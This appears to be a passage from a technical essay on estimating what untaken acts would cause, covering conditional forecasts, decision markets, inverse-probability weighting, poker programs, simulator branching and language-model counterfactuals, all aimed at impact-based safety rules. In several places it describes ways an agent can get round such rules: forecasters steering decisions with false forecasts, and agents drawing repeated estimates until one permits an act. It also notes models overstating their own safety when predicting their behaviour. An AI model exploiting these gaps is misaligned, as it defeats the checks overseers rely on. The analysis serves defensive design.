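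The bank's probability of failure is 0.2 if the predictor reports nothing, and 0.05 if it reports either 0.2 or 0.05. Suppose depositors run only if the report contains a number of 0.5 or more. Then reporting both numbers also gives a probability of 0.05, so the smallest set is {0.05, 0.2}. The regulator's case now has an answer too. If the regulator acts on the highest number in the report, the smallest set is {0.05, 0.9}. This set is correct, but the regulator can't tell from it which number applies if there is a rescue.

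The rule leaves the oracle nothing to choose, but the result depends on the default act. If rumours gave the bank a 0.6 chance of failing without a forecast, the oracle would report {0.6, 0.9} and start a run. Heitzig thinks the rule is right to leave out equilibria that a reader starting from silence would never reach. An alternative rule includes every consistent single forecast, and would give a range from 0.05 to 0.9 if the oracle had to report an interval. Someone has to choose between these rules in advance.

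Heitzig suggests using the set in the Scientist AI's scaffold, where it could replace the choice between consistent answers. Estimating f for reports that the oracle never makes remains an open problem, because outcomes are observed only for the reports it does make.

### Forecasts for each possible response

A more useful forecast would give the regulator two probabilities of the bank failing, 0.05 if there is a rescue and 0.9 if there is not. Both remain correct whatever the regulator does. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025) study such forecasts in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*. They prove that knowing the causal graph is enough to guarantee a correct conditional forecast only if the response separates the forecast from the outcome. In the simplest case, this means the forecast affects the bank only through the regulator's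 response, and nothing else influences both the response and the outcome. If other banks also read the forecast and stop lending, the guarantee fails, and the forecaster has to condition on their response too.

Boeken and colleagues call a conditional forecast observationally correct if it is right for every response that has a positive probability once the forecast is published, and counterfactually correct if it is right for the responses that then have probability zero. If the regulator is certain to rescue the bank, the forecast is observationally correct if the 0.05 given a rescue is right, and counterfactually correct if the 0.9 given no rescue is right. A safety rule that compares an act with a default the agent never takes needs a forecast that is correct in both senses.

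Ordinary scoring rules can reward a forecaster for giving a wrong forecast about the option that isn't taken. In an example that Boeken and colleagues adapt from earlier work, one option succeeds with probability 0.5 and another with probability 0.25, and the decision-maker always takes the option with the higher forecast. If the forecaster is honest, the decision-maker takes the better option and the expected squared error is 0.25. If the forecaster reports 0.2 for the better option and 0.25 for the other, the decision-maker takes the worse option and the expected squared error falls to about 0.19. The false forecast improves the forecaster's expected score and is never tested, because the decision-maker doesn't take the option it describes.

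Rewarding the forecaster for how well the decision turns out removes the reason to steer the decision-maker towards the worse option. But the forecast for the other option still only has to be low enough for the decision-maker to reject it. In the example, 0.1 or 0.4 would do as well as 0.25. Boeken and colleagues show that no proper scoring rule can require an accurate forecast for the untaken option when the decision-maker takes whichever option has the better forecast. Forecasts that only rank the acts correctly may be good enough for choosing the best one, but the robot's rule allows 2 units of extra damage, so the robot also needs to know how far apart the acts are.

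### Decision markets

In a decision market, traders bet on the consequences of each available act before someone chooses one. Bets on the acts not chosen are normally void, as they were in the logical inductor's market. *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems* (2022) describes the decision rule, which turns the forecasts into a choice, as the key to making forecasts about unchosen acts reliable.

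*Securities Based Decision Markets* (Wang and Pfeiffer, 2021) describes the standard remedy and adapts it to markets where people trade shares. The decision-maker chooses at random and gives every act a positive probability. If an act has probability φ, bets about it pay 1/φ times as much when it is chosen. The probability and the multiplier cancel, so a trader's expected payoff is the same as in an ordinary prediction market for each act.

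Suppose the depot uses a random draw to make the robot wait on 1% of days and deliver on the others. A share that would ordinarily pay $1 if the parcel floods now pays $100 if the robot waits and the parcel floods, and nothing if the robot delivers. Traders do not need to know the exact probability of waiting, but they must trust that it is above zero. The depot therefore has to make the robot wait whenever the draw selects waiting, even if the market predicts a flood. *Beyond Self-Resolution* (2026) lists some ways around this requirement, such as scoring forecasts on a proxy or on an outcome visible before the decision.

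The operators of an oracle could use the same method to check its guardrail's baseline. They could withhold a random 1% of the answers that the guardrail allows and give those outcomes 100 times the usual weight in scoring the predictor. This would test the predictor's forecasts of what happens without an answer, provided that silence is safe in those cases. To test its forecasts for blocked answers, the operators would also have to publish some answers that they expect to cause harm.

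## Estimating untaken acts in working systems

Engineers can estimate the effect of an act from records in which the system usually did something else by using inverse-probability weighting, a standard statistical method. For example, they can withhold a random 1% of an oracle's answers and give those outcomes 100 times the usual weight. The log must contain the outcome of each decision and the probability that the system would take the act.

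### Recorded randomisation

Let pᵢ be the probability that the system takes act a in decision i, given everything that influences the choice, and let yᵢ be the outcome. The estimated average outcome of a over n decisions is

V(a) = (1/n) · Σᵢ yᵢ / pᵢ

where the sum covers only the decisions in which the system took a. A decision enters the sum with probability pᵢ and then counts 1/pᵢ times, so on average each decision counts once.

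Suppose that over 100 days, the fleet of delivery robots waits on 16 of the 20 stormy days and 16 of the 80 calm ones. The stormy waits do 160 units of damage and the calm ones do none. If the log records the probability of waiting as 0.8 on each stormy day, the estimate is 160 / 0.8 / 100 = 2 units, the figure for do(wait). If the log records only the overall probability of 0.32, the estimate is 160 / 0.32 / 100 = 5 units, the same as conditioning on waiting. Weighting can therefore remove the misleading link between waits and storms, but only if the logged probabilities reflect what the pressure-sensing controller responded to.

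The method also needs every act of interest to have a positive probability in every situation of interest, a condition statisticians call positivity or overlap. If the robots never waited before a storm, the estimate would come from calm days alone and would be 0 units. An engineer could detect this problem by adding up the weights, which would total 80 instead of 100. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* notes that positivity rules out data from a fully deterministic policy, though it may hold if a system explores before settling on a policy.

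Small probabilities satisfy the condition but give poor estimates. Suppose the system takes the alternative act with probability 0.01, and the act causes harm 2% of the time. A log of 10,000 decisions will contain about 100 cases of the act and about 2 harms. The standard error is 1.4 percentage points, and there is a 13% chance that the log contains no harms. Reducing the standard error to 0.2 points would take about 490,000 decisions. At a probability of 0.0001, the log would contain about one case with a weight of 10,000, so a single harm would put the estimated harm rate at 100%. If the probability is zero, the log contains no cases, and a longer log would not make an estimate possible.

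### Poker programs that evaluate every act

With a simulator, a program can follow every act from the same point, so engineers need not wait for a random draw to select one. Poker programs have done this with great success. Zinkevich, Johanson and colleagues introduced the main technique, counterfactual regret minimisation, in *Regret Minimization in Games with Incomplete Information*. A program plays many rounds against itself and, at each decision point, calculates how much better each act would have done than its current strategy.

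A decision point I consists of what the player knows, such as its own cards and the bets so far. The regret for not taking act a there, after T rounds, is

R(I, a) = (1/T) · Σₜ wₜ(I) · [uₜ(I, a) − uₜ(I)]

Here uₜ(I) is the expected payoff from I under the strategies of round t, and uₜ(I, a) is the payoff if the player always takes a at I. The weight wₜ(I) is the probability that the cards and the opponent's play would lead to I if the player tried to get there. In the next round, the program chooses among acts in proportion to their positive regrets. If the regrets are 3 for calling, 1 for raising and −2 for folding, it calls with probability 0.75, raises with probability 0.25 and never folds.

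The program still recalculates the value of folding in later rounds, so it can correct an error about folding even after it has stopped folding. The weight also leaves out the player's own probability of reaching I. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that this ensures non-zero updates even at decision points that play rarely reaches. The opponent's strategy must still lead there with some probability.

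Zinkevich and colleagues applied the technique to a simplified form of two-player Texas hold'em with 1.65 trillion game states, about a hundred times more than earlier methods could handle. They ran it for 2 billion rounds, which took less than 14 days on four processors. Within the simplified game, the best possible opponent could then win only 2.2 thousandths of a small bet per hand against the resulting strategy, compared with the 750 thousandths that a player who always folds loses. According to *ESCHER* (2022), all superhuman poker programs have used advanced versions of the technique. One of them, Pluribus, beat a group of 13 professionals over 10,000 hands, playing five at a time, according to Carnegie Mellon University.

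Poker suits the method unusually well because the programmers know the rules exactly, each decision allows only a few acts, and the payoff is in chips. The program's own choice is an input to the calculation, as it was for Alexei with his video game.

### Branching from a saved state

A robot's designer has no exact rules for how lawns and weather behave, and often relies on a learned world model, a neural network trained to predict what follows each act. The model's training logs show only one act from each state. *Two Actions from One State* (Wu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) proves a version of the positivity condition for such models, assuming that outcomes respond roughly linearly to acts. If the policy never varies its act in some direction within a given state, the logs contain no information about the effect of such a change, even if the policy takes many different acts across different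 states.

Their remedy uses a simulator to restore a logged state and run both the logged act and an alternative. They train the model to match the difference between the two outcomes and to reconstruct the earlier state. In a simple navigation task, they measured how well a linear readout of the model's predictions recovered the resulting state and, separately, the difference between two acts. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than a constant guess. The ordinary model scored 0.91 on states and −0.10 on differences. The retrained model scored 0.98 and 0.69.

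So a model can predict well and still be useless for comparing an act with a default. The remedy has limits. In a task with a robot arm and a cube, it raised the score on differences only from 0.00 to 0.06. When the alternative acts varied in only some directions, the model scored 0.64 on changes in those directions and 0.10 in the others. But the data are efficient when they cover the right acts. In a world where acts had different effects in four hidden zones, 60% more ordinary data raised the success rate on trips between zones from 35% to 38%, while about 1,000 pairs of branches raised it to 48%.

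Subramanian (2026), in *Counterfactual Action Evaluation, Observation Bottlenecks, and Representation Geometry*, used branches to test a small model of soft objects that deform when pushed. In 41.5% of cases, two different commands led to identical images one step later, although the simulated particles had moved differently. No model trained on such images could learn the difference from that step alone. Even in the 579 pairs with the most visible differences, the model's prediction typically changed only 0.5% as much as its target in one training run and 2% in another, measured by squared distance. A safety rule that relied on this model would register almost no difference between any act and the default, so it would allow nearly everything.

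Comparing possible actions more accurately can improve control. In *pico-WAM*, Pandya (2026) trained a model on 206 demonstrations of pushing a T-shaped block onto a target, with and without 6,013 simulator branches. Over 15 training runs, the branches raised the correlation between the model's ranking of plans and the true ranking from 0.49 to 0.80. With the better of two planners, the block's coverage of the target rose from 43.8% to 78.4%. A policy that only imitated the demonstrations covered almost as much, 78.3%, but completed the task less often. In *Learning Counterfactual World Models for Embodied Reasoning under Partial Observability*, Zhou and Zhang (2026) trained a model to distinguish futures that look alike but have different outcomes. It succeeded at pushing partly hidden objects 74.6% of the time, compared with 65.1% for the best of five other models.

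All these experiments depend on a simulator that can return to a saved state. *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* (2026) points out that real driving gives one outcome per episode, so it takes its 186 test cases from reruns of a simulated world. For *BranchDrive*, Khanzada, Sridhar and Kwon (2026) collected 606 driving decisions with 13 simulated futures each, one for the expert's manoeuvre and 12 for alternatives. They replayed each route from the start instead of restoring a snapshot, so they do not assume that the branches begin in exactly the same state. Checks on the quality of the replays and recordings left 7,878 usable runs out of 24,116 attempts.

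### The same bad luck in both branches

If the simulator draws new weather for each branch, a storm may strike only one, and the difference in damage will be partly due to the weather. *Twin Rollouts* (2026) therefore proposes giving both branches the same sequence of random numbers. *Look Back* (2026) describes world models trained on such pairs. When the effects of acts are more predictable than the environment, these models are easier to learn than ordinary ones and produce better policies.

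Without a simulator, ordinary logs cannot show what another act would have done in one particular event, just as trials could not show it for an individual patient. *Counterfactual World Models* (2026) offers a partial remedy, which is to add the predicted difference between the acts to the observed outcome:

estimated outcome of b = observed outcome of a + (prediction for b − prediction for a)

For a boat in an unseen current, the observed outcome shows how far the current pushed it, and the prediction gives the effect of a different heading. In four simulated environments, the method raised the share of variation that the model explained from 38–46% to 86–96%. It assumes that the act and the disturbance work like separate forces over a short time, which is not true for the delivery robot. If the robot delivers on a stormy day and does 5 units of damage, the formula gives 5 + (2 − 5) = 2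 units for waiting. Waiting would actually have done 10 units, because the storm ruins the parcel only if the robot is still in the yard.

### Acts that are strings of text

A different act in the same situation is hard to define for an agent built on a language model. The agent's act is a string of tokens, the short pieces of text that the model produces one at a time. If each of 50 tokens has a probability of one half, the whole string has a probability of about one in a quadrillion. That is above zero, so positivity holds, but it is too small for inverse-probability weighting to be practical unless engineers group strings into larger acts such as "refuse". Such a group may be too broad, because a curt refusal and a referral to a doctor both withhold the answer but may affect the user very differently.

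The same string can also mean different things in different contexts. In *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents*, Pona, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) describe an agent in a text game that meets a bear and picks option 2, which is to hide. They consider what it would have done if it had met a lion in a jungle, where option 2 is to face the lion. Earlier methods infer the random draws that produced the observed tokens and reuse them with the new prompt. This makes the agent more likely to pick option 2, although it is now the reckless choice.

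Pona and colleagues add a variable for the meaning of the act, such as whether it is courageous. Their method has three steps:

1. From the observed meaning, infer the hidden random factors that affect meaning.
2. Apply those factors in the new context to get probabilities for each meaning there.
3. Make each possible act more or less likely according to how well it fits those meanings.

One test altered the internal representations of GPT-2-XL, an older language model, so that biographies about men became biographies about women. Ideally, the person's profession would stay the same. Across 250 biographies, the most probable profession changed in 4% of cases with the new method and 40% with the token-level method. Another test measured how often changing the last token of a prompt changed the emotion in the continuation. For GPT-2-XL, the emotion changed in 2% of cases with the new method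 and 32% with the token-level method. For Llama-3.2-1B, the rates were 5% and 37%.

These figures measure consistency, and the method is designed to preserve the categories that the tests check. Nobody knows what the models "would have written", so the answers cannot be checked for correctness. The results were less consistent when another language model chose the categories. For Llama-3.2-1B, the category then changed in 41% of cases, compared with 67% for the token-level method.

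The experiments also change the situation and infer the act, whereas a safety objective depends on what a different act would have caused in the same situation. An engineer can test this by saving an agent's files and messages, inserting a different act and letting the agent continue. But a language model continues whatever text it receives, so it may treat an inserted refusal as evidence that the user was dangerous. The continuation would then contain the same evidential error that the robot's planner made about storms.

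### Asking a model what it would do

It would be easier to ask the agent what it would have done, but Blandfort and Pawar's results are discouraging. They showed models their own measured behaviour on related tasks, and the models' predictions correlated with their actual behaviour at 0.19. Predictions from a separate model given the same records correlated at 0.28, and the average behaviour of other models correlated at 0.53. The self-reports of the three frontier models they tested were not significantly more accurate than those of smaller models.

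The errors were also biased in the models' favor. On evaluations where a high rate was harmful, models estimated rates 0.15 lower for themselves than for "capable AI agents in general". A safety rule that relied on a model's predictions of its own behavior would therefore tend to be too permissive.

Training can help in some cases. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) describes a study of models trained to have arbitrary preferences. The weights they reported giving each feature of a choice correlated with their real weights at 0.54 and 0.50. The models may have been recalling stored facts about their preferences rather than observing how they made the decision. *Introspective Coupling* (2026) presents more favourable evidence. Its models learned from a fixed set of answers to predict their own behaviour under changed inputs. As their behaviour drifted away from those answers, their predictions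 followed, although nothing in the training described the drift.

Running a model with a changed prompt is a more reliable way to learn what it would have decided than asking it. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that models overwhelmingly fail to estimate what they would have decided in a counterfactual situation. Its remedy is to let the model call a fresh copy of itself with the changed prompt and see what the copy decides. This shows only what the model does with different information, so estimating what an act would do to the user still requires a simulator or an experiment.

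Records of behaviour do not always help an outside observer either. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* describes a medical AI that knows the effects of every treatment in its usual patients, and an observer who has complete data on those effects. The AI then treats patients who also take a drug that keeps their blood pressure fixed. Two possible internal models fit all the earlier data but imply opposite treatments for these patients.

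### Fixing the default and separating the valuation

If acts are strings, someone has to specify which string or tool call counts as the default. The insurance scheme in *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* covers only acts with outside effects, such as payments and emails, and not the agent's internal reasoning. The contract names a default for each act in advance so that the operator can't pick the cheapest one. Each default has the same purpose as the act but involves less commitment. For example, the default for "send email" is "save draft", and the default for "pay invoice" is "draft payment for approval".

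The scheme also fixes what happens after the act. With a for the act, a₀ for its default, π for the fixed policy that follows and L for the eventual loss, the charge is

ρ(L after do(a), then π) − ρ(L after do(a₀), then π)

where ρ converts an uncertain loss into a single risk figure. Without a fixed π, the agent could have a policy of sending every saved draft a minute later. The two terms would then be almost equal, and even a very harmful email would cost almost nothing.

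The scheme can take these values from a simulator, a causal world model or an estimate from logs, but there are good reasons not to take them from the agent being scored. An agent's training may reward it for overestimating the danger of the default, as with the reseeded lawn. A planner also tends to select plans whose value it has overestimated. Pandya's planner predicted that its chosen plans would bring the block 10.9 pixels closer to the target, but they brought it only 1.2 pixels closer. When Pandya kept the learned plans but had the simulator score them, coverage of the target rose by 12.2 percentage points. Wu and colleagues found a similar advantage for measured outcomes. The score on differences fell from 0.69 to 0.28 when they used imagined outcomes for the alternative acts instead of measured ones.

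Even an unbiased estimator is unsafe if the agent controls when it runs. Suppose the robot's baseline for waiting is noisy, and each new estimate has a 10% chance of being high enough to permit delivery. An agent that can request 20 independent estimates and use the highest will get permission 88% of the time. The estimator should therefore run once, outside the agent's control, or the rule should use all the results.

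The rule can also allow for uncertainty by using a low estimate of the default's harm, since overestimating that harm is the dangerous error. With 50 forced waits, the robot's baseline of 2 units has a standard error of about 0.6. Subtracting two standard errors gives 0.8, so the rule would allow delivery only if it did at most 2.8 units of damage. A rule this cautious may reject every alternative to the default. Khanzada and colleagues' model chose better manoeuvres on average, cutting a measure of regret from 0.267 to 0.150. But when they added a guard that allowed for errors in the predicted distance to other vehicles, the guard rejected every alternative to the expert's manoeuvre.

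### Effects of being predictable

All these methods can miss effects that come from others predicting what the agent will do. Inverse-probability weighting, like exploration, measures only the effect of an unexpected act. A simulator has the same limitation if both branches start after the depot has decided whether to cover the yard.

Rock, paper, scissors shows how large this effect can be. In an experiment against an opponent who plays all three equally often, Rock will win as often as it loses. But a player who then always plays Rock will lose every round once the opponent notices and switches to Paper. Facebook AI, which helped develop Pluribus, makes the same point about poker, where the value of an act depends on how often the player chooses it. Counterfactual regret minimisation can account for this because it includes the opponent in the calculation, and the opponent's strategy changes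 from round to round. Even so, Pluribus does not adapt to its opponents. Brown and Sandholm explain in *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* that a player who departs from equilibrium to exploit an opponent's weakness generally becomes exploitable too.

To do the same for the robot, engineers would have to start the branch before the depot makes its forecast, change the robot's policy in that branch, and simulate how the depot responds. This requires a list of everyone who predicts the robot and a model of how each one does it. Alternatively, they could assign whole policies at random to different depots and give the staff time to learn what their robots do. A trial in 20 depots would give only 20 independent results, even if the robots made 10,000 decisions.
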